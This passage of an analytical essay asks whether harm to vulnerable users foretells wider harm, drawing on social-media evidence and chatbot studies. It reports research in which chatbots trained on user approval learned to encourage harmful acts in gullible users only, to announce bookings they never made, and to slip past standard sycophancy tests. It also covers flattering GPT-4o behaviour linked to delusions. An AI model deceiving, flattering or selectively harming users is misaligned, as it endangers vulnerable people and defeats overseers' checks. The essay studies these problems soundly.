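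The evidence that social media harms some people more than others is fairly good for young women on Instagram and for people of certain ages. It is weaker for people who were already unhappy, which is what "vulnerable" means in most monitoring proposals.

### The time that was lost

Eating-disorder charities were complaining in 2001 about websites that encouraged anorexia, and Yahoo removed some of these sites that year. In 2012 Tumblr and then Instagram, then less than two years old, banned posts promoting eating disorders or self-harm. By then Instagram's managers must have known that some users were encouraging one another's illnesses.

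Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In the six months before her death, she saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram, including 2,100 about depression, self-harm or suicide. Her father began speaking publicly about this in January 2019, and Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm the next month. In September 2022, the coroner at her inquest concluded that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act, which gives platforms duties to protect children, became law in October 2023.

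Meanwhile, Meta had been collecting its own evidence. Its researchers circulated slides on teenage girls and body image in October 2019, and in 2020 they ran an experiment called Project Mercury, which pointed to harm among users in general. The public learned of the slides in September 2021 and of the experiment in November 2025. According to a court filing described in Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, Meta told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

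How much lead time this wasted depends on what counts as the first usable signal. The websites of 2001 are a poor starting point because people had to go looking for them, so these sites gave little indication of what an automated feed would do. The company's research became public more than nine years after Instagram's ban in April 2012 and 23 months after the slides of October 2019. The shorter delay is easier to defend because the ban shows only that Instagram knew of dangerous posts, while the slides show that its researchers had asked users about the effects.

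Courts took longer. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported on 25 March that a Los Angeles jury had found that Meta and YouTube harmed a child, one day after a verdict in New Mexico. A judge let the $6 million Los Angeles verdict stand (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. That month a second young plaintiff dropped his case days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

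The largest case ended on 26 August, when Meta settled with 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's teen social media settlement* puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion and notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. By default, the apps will restrict minors' access between midnight and 6 a.m. Scientific American reports that the settlement also provides for an independent auditor and a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. The settlement came almost seven years after the slides. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that in October, Meta settled another lawsuit mid-trial, brought by a teenager who blamed its apps for her mental health problems.

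These cases can't show whether harm to vulnerable users came first. A civil jury decides whether a product probably harmed a particular plaintiff, and a settlement doesn't decide even that. The other dates in the sequence mark when people noticed harm or acted on it, which may be years after it began.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary users were affected just as early. Haidt and Rausch cite a study that compared American colleges by when they gained access to Facebook, which opened to them in stages between 2004 and 2006. In that study, symptoms of mental illness increased soon after Facebook arrived on a campus. If that is right, general harm to students began years before Instagram existed, and nobody recognised it because it was mild and spread across thousands of people. As with haemophilia patients and the blood supply, the most visible injuries may have produced the first warning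 even though other injuries came earlier.

### The dispute over everyone else

Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers in general. Haidt and Rausch think it has caused a substantial part of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) found that social media use and life satisfaction affected each other over time, but that the effects were "small at best". The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* that associations found over time suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently.

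Haidt and Rausch answer that the three studies Odgers cited do not support this. They point to a study of 6,595 American adolescents in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. Orben's 2022 analysis falls between the two positions, since greater use predicted lower satisfaction at certain ages and lower satisfaction predicted slightly greater use at every age.

The two camps often cite numbers that conflict less than they seem to. A review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, which is practically zero. But that average combined measures of friendship and life satisfaction with measures of illness. The correlation was 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety. A correlation of 0.13 means that social media use explains less than 2 per cent of the variation in depression between people, but the heaviest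 and lightest users can still differ greatly. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five hours a day or more were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. Neither the correlation nor the British comparison shows what caused the depression.

Experiments in which people reduce or stop their social media use come closer to showing a cause. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten of them. The table compares its result with those of the largest single experiment and two other reviews that Haidt and Rausch discuss.

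| Evidence | Participants | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Ferguson's review of 27 studies | – | 0.09 in well-being (could be zero) |
| Review of 32 trials | 5,544 | 0.19 in depression, 0.28 in anxiety |
| May and colleagues' review of 10 trials | 1,491 | 0.25 in depression |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | 19,857 | 0.060 in emotional state |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | 15,585 | 0.041 in emotional state |

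Some of the disagreement comes from the length of the break. When other researchers reanalysed Ferguson's data, people who gave up social media for less than a week felt 0.175 standard deviations worse, and people who gave it up for longer felt 0.156 standard deviations better. Haidt and Rausch attribute the early dip to something like withdrawal. If they are right, a company that tested its product by asking users to take a weekend off could mistake withdrawal for evidence that the product was good for them.

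The gap between the small trials and the largest experiment is harder to explain. Allcott and colleagues studied adults, and their comparison group also took a week off, which may have hidden part of the benefit. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with those apps more than with life offline. But participants in all these trials know they have given up social media and can guess what the researchers expect, which may inflate the results of small and large trials alike.

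Meta's Project Mercury has the same weakness. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, Meta asked a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate Facebook for a week. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes the internal finding that these users reported "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". Meta called off further work and, in internal documents, dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. In *Meta defends itself against discontinued report showing harm* (TechCentral.ie, 2025), Meta denied suppressing the result and said it had stopped because of concerns about the study. The objection is reasonable, but it was also a reason to run a better experiment. Meta published nothing, so for five years outsiders could not evaluate the result or try to replicate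 it.

Even an effect of 0.06 standard deviations might matter across a population. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being questionnaire with an average score of about 51, a standard deviation of about 7, and a cut-off of 41 for probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7 per cent of people fall below the cut-off. If everybody's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average improvement in well-being in the review of 32 trials, that share would fall by about a third, to 5.0 per cent. A rise of 0.060, the Facebook result, would reduce it only to 6.8 per cent. Among the 39 million American teenagers whom Haidt and Rausch estimate use social media, that would still mean over 300,000 fewer with probable depression.

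Both calculations assume that everyone moves by the same amount. An average improvement of 0.06 could equally mean that 6 per cent of people improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. In that case, only a susceptible minority would be harmed, and their experience would not help predict harm to the majority. The Dutch diaries suggest that effects on mood are more widespread, at least on TikTok and YouTube, but they measured ordinary unhappiness, not depression or eating disorders.

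Comparisons between places also give mixed evidence. Haidt and Rausch cite four studies, from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, in which mental health worsened where fast internet arrived, especially among young people and women. In international school surveys, 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Yet heise online's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) reports that well-being among people under 25 has fallen considerably in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but that young people in some other regions are happier than they were twenty years ago. Social media spread in those regions too, so any general harm must depend heavily on local conditions or on how people use it.

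The forecasting claim therefore has only partial support. Someone who took the eating-disorder posts of 2012 as a warning about Instagram would have been right to worry about young women in general, judging by the 2020 experiment. But they probably would not have guessed that Facebook would affect people over 35 more than younger adults, which Allcott and colleagues also found. No one can now establish whether the wider harm followed the severe cases or was there from the start, because nobody in 2012 was asking a representative group of Instagram users how they felt.

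## How chatbots come to harm some users and not others

A chatbot bases each reply on what the user has already said, so two people with the same problem can get quite different advice. The threshold model doesn't account for this, because it assumed that everyone used the same product and that people differed in how much of it they could tolerate. With a chatbot, a vulnerable user may have a low threshold and also receive worse replies than other users.

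Any average can hide harm to a minority, but chatbot testers may also miss the harmful replies altogether. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, so testers who don't write as vulnerable users do may never see the replies those users get.

### Training on users' approval

Developers first train a language model on vast amounts of text, then adjust it using feedback on its replies. They used to get most of this feedback from paid raters, but chatbot users also provide it for free by clicking thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests what can happen when developers train on this user feedback.

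The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and is now long out of date. In each round, the model replied to many users, all simulated by other language models, and these users rated the replies. Training then made the best-rated kinds of reply more likely and the worst-rated kinds less likely before the next round.

In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when it supported them. The original model almost never supported them, but after a few rounds of training it did so reliably. In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to announce bookings it had not made.

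In these first runs, Williams and colleagues assumed that every user would reward a bad reply. That is unrealistic for therapy, because many people would rather hear a hard truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Harmful replies could win the approval of users they called "gameable", whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' descriptions implied that they were independent, and these users rated replies more sensibly.

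Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller percentages. It also persisted when the gameable users were no longer described to the model as gullible, so the model must have been able to use other cues.

Williams and colleagues call this targeting, but it requires no intention from the model. To see why training would produce it, suppose that 70 per cent of ordinary users approve of a responsible reply and 10 per cent approve of a harmful one, while 20 per cent of gameable users approve of the responsible reply and 80 per cent approve of the harmful one.

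| How the chatbot behaves | Approval, other users (98%) | Approval, gameable users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibly with everyone | 70% | 20% | 69.0% |
| Harmfully with everyone | 10% | 80% | 11.4% |
| Harmfully with gameable users only | 70% | 80% | 70.2% |

Selective harm gets the highest score, so training that rewards approval will push the model towards it if the model can tell the two groups apart. A manager who watched only the average would see approval rise by 1.2 percentage points and could reasonably take that as an improvement.

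Targeting also weakens the case for using vulnerable users' injuries to predict harm to others. In the therapy setting, the other users never receive the harmful replies, so they could use the chatbot for years without suffering the same injury. In the booking setting, by contrast, no user can see that the tool has failed, so it can win almost anyone's approval by lying, and the first complaints would be a good guide to what everyone else was experiencing.

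### Why the usual tests missed it

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, such as abusive language. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 per cent of the therapy users were gameable, the trained models scored the same as the original.

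The tests use the same general questions for every model, and these questions contain few of the cues that set off the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues compare the harmful behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later triggers with a particular phrase. Here no attacker planted the behaviour, and the trigger was the way a certain kind of person writes.

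Sampling real conversations at random would help only if the sample were large. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36 per cent chance of including none of theirs.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. When they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, the therapy chatbot went on encouraging harm at nearly the same rate. Its scores on the public tests improved, however, so a developer relying on them would have thought the remedy had worked. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced harm, but in the booking setting it made the chatbot switch from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, which would be harder to notice.

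Having the model write out its reasoning before it replied didn't help much either. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good.

A second model could detect the bad therapy replies when given the actual conversations. But only the developer has those conversations, so outside testers would have to guess which kinds of user to imitate.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model. But the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and attempts to train on longer ones were unstable. A more serious limitation is that real people may not reward harmful replies as the simulated users did. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority doing so would be enough, and they cite a concurrent study by Wen and others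 in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the people rating them.

### What real users approve of

Better evidence came from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act in ways they would regret. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which held the data but also had a stake in the results.

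Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average only when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice, or adopted its moral judgements, against their own values. These users often expressed regret.

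Complaints from harmed users may not provide the warning. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy with a chatbot's help is likely to think that the chatbot was the only one who listened, so any complaint will probably come from a relative.

The ratings are limited evidence because people choose which conversations to rate, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But the ratings support the targeting experiment's assumption that some real users reward replies that may harm them.

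Whether users' approval of harmful replies makes a released chatbot worse depends on how its developer uses that approval. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite harmful replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were harmful. The model therefore gave harmful replies less of an advantage than users' raw ratings would suggest, but did little to discourage them. OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update whose training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Neither case shows that a released chatbot has learned to single out gullible people. Testing for that would require comparing a chatbot's replies to different kinds of users before and after training on user ratings.

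### How often risky conversations happen

To estimate frequencies, Sharma and colleagues used a separate random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, which they analyzed with software that prevented them from seeing individual transcripts. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations, roughly 110,000, for risk and for signs that the user was vulnerable.

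About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, meaning an acute crisis or something close to it. About one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, meaning the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. In about one in 2,100 (0.048 per cent), the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The researchers consider this last figure a lower bound because many people would never come back to report what happened next.

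At 100 million conversations a day, the first two rates would mean roughly 300,000 conversations with severely vulnerable users and 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. One person in a bad week could account for dozens of these conversations, so we can't infer from these counts how many people were at risk.

The overall rate also depends heavily on what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40 per cent of conversations, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, the overall rate would fall without anyone becoming safer.

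Conversations with more severe signs of vulnerability were more likely to have moderate or severe potential for harm, and that potential was more likely to be followed by signs of actual harm. But actual harm was most strongly associated with emotional attachment to the chatbot and with treating it as an authority. A user who is not in crisis but writes "you know better than me" may therefore deserve attention too.

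This is evidence that vulnerable users suffer more harm, or at least have more conversations that could harm them, but it shows almost nothing about whether they are harmed earlier. In the rated conversations, both risk and signs of vulnerability increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the users were in more trouble, had become more willing to talk about it, or were different people. The researchers also looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow anyone from a first bad conversation to a later injury.

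### One model rating both vulnerability and harm

Claude Opus 4.5 rated both vulnerability and risk from the same transcript, which further weakens the evidence for a link between them. If an emotional conversation made the model overestimate both the user's distress and the danger of the replies, the two ratings would rise together even without a real connection.

When the outcomes are rare, a few mistakes of this kind can create a large false difference in risk. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations involve a vulnerable user, that 1,000 contain harmful replies, and that the two are unrelated, so ten conversations have both. Now suppose that the rating model wrongly marks another 100 emotional conversations as both vulnerable and harmful. The ratings will then show harm in 110 of 1,100 vulnerable conversations, or 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Errors in one conversation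 per thousand have made harmful replies appear ten times as common in vulnerable conversations, when they are actually equally common in both groups.

Sharma and colleagues checked Opus 4.5's ratings against a person's. The model chose the same severity level 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. But they checked only 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales, and deliberately included many severe ones. This sample could show that the model generally applied the scales correctly, but it was too small to detect a shared error that affected one conversation in a thousand.

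Part of the link between vulnerability and harm also comes from the definitions. Under the instructions for rating distorted beliefs, validation counted as more severe when the stakes were high, and mental health crises were listed among the high-stakes subjects. The same flattering reply could therefore get a higher harm rating because the user was in crisis. This is sensible for deciding which conversations need attention first, but it makes the ratings a poor test of whether chatbots reply worse to people in crisis. Since the clearest example of a severe distortion is confirming a delusion, many users in the severe category would look vulnerable almost by definition.

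The published figures do not show how much of the link is inflated. I expect a good part of it is real, because a person in acute distress plausibly does ask for more validation and more instructions than someone fixing a spreadsheet. The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction. A better design would have one rater judge vulnerability from the user's messages alone and another judge the replies on a scale that ignored the user's condition. Taking the vulnerability rating from an earlier conversation would be better still, because it would also establish whether the vulnerability or the replies came first.

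### Conversations that make a vulnerability worse

Researchers who simulate users don't need to rate their vulnerability, because they can assign it. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Veith Weilnhammer, Matthew Nour and colleagues combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a simulated user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. A language model played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

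*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, a preprint by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), explains the pattern it is named after. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether an object is contaminated, and the chatbot says it is safe. The answer brings brief relief, which teaches the person to ask again whenever the doubt returns, so the compulsion persists. Someone without the disorder might ask once, get the same answer and forget about it. The same reply can therefore harm one user and help another.

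In the preprint, concerning replies were most common with users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. These replies tended to build up as the conversation went on, although some chatbots improved after a bad start. A test that scores only the reply to a single message would miss much of this.

The kind of failure also varied by condition. Replies leaned towards encouraging dependence or avoidance with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, and more towards stigma and harm to other people with mania and psychosis. The harms seen in one group may therefore be a poor guide to those in another, just as the drug caused different movement problems in the young and the old.

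Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones, but Grok 4 had the highest average score for concerning behaviour despite being newer than most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest. These averages don't show how much a chatbot's behaviour could vary with the user's condition. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were close to the other chatbots when the user had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse when the user was manic, so a company that tested only users with obsessive-compulsive disorder would have learned little about the risk to manic users. All nine chatbots came out in 2024 or 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

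### Changing one reply

A peer reviewer of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* objected that concerning replies might accumulate because the chatbots escalated regardless of what the user said, in which case there would be no loop. According to the peer review file, the researchers added two experiments in response. They found 518 conversations in which a reply scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern and at least one more exchange followed, and used the first such reply in each. They excluded two of these conversations because they were the only ones from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

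In the first experiment, researchers rewrote the user's message before a concerning reply to make it less insistent, and the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. The chatbots were evidently responding to pressure from the user. In the second experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next reply scored about 0.7 points lower on the ten-point scale than in the original conversation, and the reply five exchanges later still scored 0.4 points lower.

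That is a useful but modest improvement. The University of Oxford's summary attributes it to replacing an early response, though in some conversations the replaced response came as late as the eighth exchange. Chatbots base each reply partly on their own earlier ones, so a cautious reply makes another cautious reply more likely. It is unclear whether a frightened person would also calm down. The simulated users had instructions to keep steering towards their goal, which the researchers say makes changes in the users' behaviour hard to interpret.

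### How far to trust the scores

The University of Oxford reports more than 90,000 "clinical ratings", which language models made using clinical scales. To check them, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 single exchanges. They found most of the simulated users' messages realistic, with an average score of 4.14 out of 5. The correlation between a doctor's safety score and the model's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors who scored the same exchange.

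The model agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, which was not very well. Most of the doctors did not disclose a specialty, and most who did were general practitioners or had no specialty. Psychiatrists might have agreed more. One psychiatrist on the research team scored whole conversations and agreed with the model more closely, but he had helped design the study.

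The researchers also asked four of the tested chatbots to score conversations, including their own. On average, each rated its own replies 0.9 points less concerning than the other three did, although the gap was only 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main results avoided this problem because the models that scored the conversations were not among the nine tested. The problem could still have affected the study of real Claude conversations, because Opus 4.5 had produced roughly an eighth of the conversations that Anthropic sampled. If Opus 4.5 scored its own replies leniently, harm would look rarer than it was.

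Even studies that assign vulnerability in advance can have trouble separating its effect from that of the conversation's subject. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* gives instructions for a comparison group of psychologically healthy users, who talk about everyday troubles such as a postponed email or a job they might leave. The manic users talk about huge financial bets and doing without sleep. If chatbots score worse with the manic users, the cause may be the users' condition, the more dangerous subject, or both. Separating these causes would require a healthy user and a manic user who ask about the same bet.

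### What simulated users can and cannot replace

Simulated users are good for finding faults before release. A developer can test every new version with the same 30 simulated users, including some in states of mind that no ethics committee would let researchers provoke in a real person. The developer can also change one message and see what happens differently, which is almost impossible with real conversations.

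Simulated users cannot show how often chatbots give bad replies in ordinary use. Those in the study were told to steer the chatbot towards a bad reply without revealing their purpose, and the University of Oxford warns against treating the results as estimates for ordinary use. The 1.5 million real conversations are far better for estimating frequency, despite their faults.

The study has the same limits as Dohnány and colleagues' simulations, which were short and had no human participants. The researchers also used the chatbots through programming interfaces, without the memory of past conversations or the extra safety filters that a consumer product may have. Those differences could make the consumer product either safer or more dangerous than the version tested.

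A model can simulate a vulnerability only if somebody has thought of it first, and this is the most important gap for an early warning system. Psychiatrists already knew about the five in the study. A recent widow or an exhausted new parent would appear only if someone had written that character, and the researchers acknowledge that no finite set of simulations will find every dangerous combination. A developer can learn about the users nobody thought to simulate only by watching what happens after release.

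## Checking whether the 2025 ChatGPT cases gave early notice

Some ChatGPT users were already showing AI-associated delusions when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. AI-associated delusions ("AI psychosis" in the press) are delusions that arise or worsen during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them. Journalists and OpenAI have since published enough dates to check whether problems among vulnerable users gave the company earlier notice than its other sources of information did.

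### Warnings before 2025

OpenAI's staff were arguing about vulnerable users two years before ChatGPT came out. In 2020, the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app where users create chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

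Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. One interviewee, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, had tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it risky to supply the model to Replika, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. These steps dealt with one customer and one kind of content. Until late 2024, OpenAI had never studied whether ChatGPT's users were becoming emotionally attached to it.

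In 2023 a warning came from Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to people seeking help. Psychologists and psychiatrists had written its replies, and two small studies had found that it reduced concern about weight. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa, and it gave her advice on losing weight. Michigan Public (2023) attributes the advice to AI features added after the original design. According to Fortune (2023), the charity took Tessa offline the day after it learned of the problem.

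Maxwell gave useful warning without falling ill again, because she recognised the suggestions as ones that had led to her own eating disorder. Tessa's operator told the Daily Dot that over 2,500 people had already used the chatbot. No one has reported how many of them got similar advice or for how long, so it is unclear how early her warning came. The case is also weak evidence about how the advice affects other people, since many dieters get the same advice from a doctor or a magazine and come to no harm.

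The closest prediction of the 2025 cases came in August 2023, when the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) recounts that Østergaard thought talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, might cause a mental conflict that could feed delusions in people prone to them. Østergaard also thought the danger would be greater if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. The editorial gave imaginary examples, such as a user who believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, or one who believes they have used it to devise a plan to save the planet.

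This was 20 months before the April update, but there were no verified cases at the time. Østergaard later wrote in *Chatbots and delusions* that the concern was "merely based on speculation". It was therefore a hypothesis and not yet a signal. OpenAI could have used it to decide what to search for, but not to determine whether any harm had begun.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI, another company's role-playing service. He had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). His mother raised the alarm publicly in October 2024, about eight months after his death, when she filed a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into an abusive relationship and that he had become increasingly isolated.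 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

### Three warnings in the spring of 2025

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior staff and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar". Nobody has published the number of emails or the senders' medical histories, so the only evidence that these were vulnerable users is what they wrote.

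OpenAI's own staff gave the next warning. In April, engineers were choosing between several new versions of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They gave the best candidates to small groups of users, who preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH by hand, which the company calls a "vibe check", and disliked it.

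Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, says no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy but some felt the model was "slightly off". Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in particular. In both accounts, the company overruled the testers because trial users had liked HH.

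OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Ordinary users immediately complained about the flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A post on OpenAI's own forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected that the model called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes "divine". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version.

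The table compares the dates of these warnings with two later dates, the start of the withdrawal and the 7 August release of GPT-5, which OpenAI had made less validating.

| Warning | When it came | Before the withdrawal | Before GPT-5 | Result in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange emails from users | March | 4 to 8 weeks | 4 to 5 months | An inquiry, but no known change to ChatGPT |
| Staff "vibe check" | Before 24 April | At least 4 days | At least 15 weeks | Managers overruled it |
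| Ordinary users' complaints about flattery | From 24 April | Up to 4 days | About 15 weeks | OpenAI withdrew the update |

Ordinary users' complaints caused the withdrawal. OpenAI says it also considered internal signals during the two days after release, but neither account connects the decision to the March emails, which gave the earliest warning.

One likely reason is that anyone could check the complaints about flattery in a minute by typing in a bad business idea. But a user may take weeks of conversation to become convinced that ChatGPT has revealed the secrets of the universe, and an engineer who reads about it in an email can't quickly reproduce it.

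### What OpenAI was not looking for

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for talk of self-harm or signs of psychological distress. The company therefore could not tell how common conversations like those in the emails were.

OpenAI's tests before release had a similar gap. The company checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, even though a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Trials with small groups of users measured approval and how often people came back. A person developing a delusion who returned every day to discuss it would have looked satisfied by both measures.

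Those trials could have provided much better evidence. They gave different versions of ChatGPT to different users over the same period, so a difference in distress between the groups would have been hard to attribute to the news or the time of year. Suppose each version had 100,000 trial users, and 50 people in each group would normally show acute distress in a week. If HH had doubled that number to 100, the difference would have been at least four times the usual chance variation. A rise from 50 to 60 would probably have gone unnoticed.

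OpenAI had one study of its users' well-being. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, which could mean that heavy use harmed them or that unhappy people used ChatGPT more. The results came out in March 2025, the same month as the emails. According to a longer copy of the Times investigation at the MIT Media Lab, the safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the idea for months.

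### After the withdrawal

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. The company chose it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. But Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. GG was one of them, so hundreds of millions of people kept using a version that he considered too flattering.

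Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of what happened that year. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH. Ordinary users complained strongly about HH, which was an extreme version, but their complaints did not lead OpenAI to remove the milder version that vulnerable users were also talking to.

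OpenAI made the larger changes later. After Raine's parents sued in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Psychiatric Times reported that it also admitted its chatbot had been "too agreeable". GPT-5, released that month, resisted delusional ideas more, and an October update was meant to help it recognise distress and calm conversations. By then OpenAI was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges.

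Some users hated the safer model, calling it cold and saying they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Altman said ChatGPT could be friendlier again because OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

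Ordinary users' complaints pushed OpenAI towards less flattery in April, but towards more warmth by autumn. A company can't rely on such complaints to protect vulnerable users, because what irritates most users is only sometimes what endangers a few. People also disagree about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about it in only about 9.5 per cent of the user discussions it analysed, and some users valued the validation as a kind of therapy.

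### Whether ordinary users were affected too

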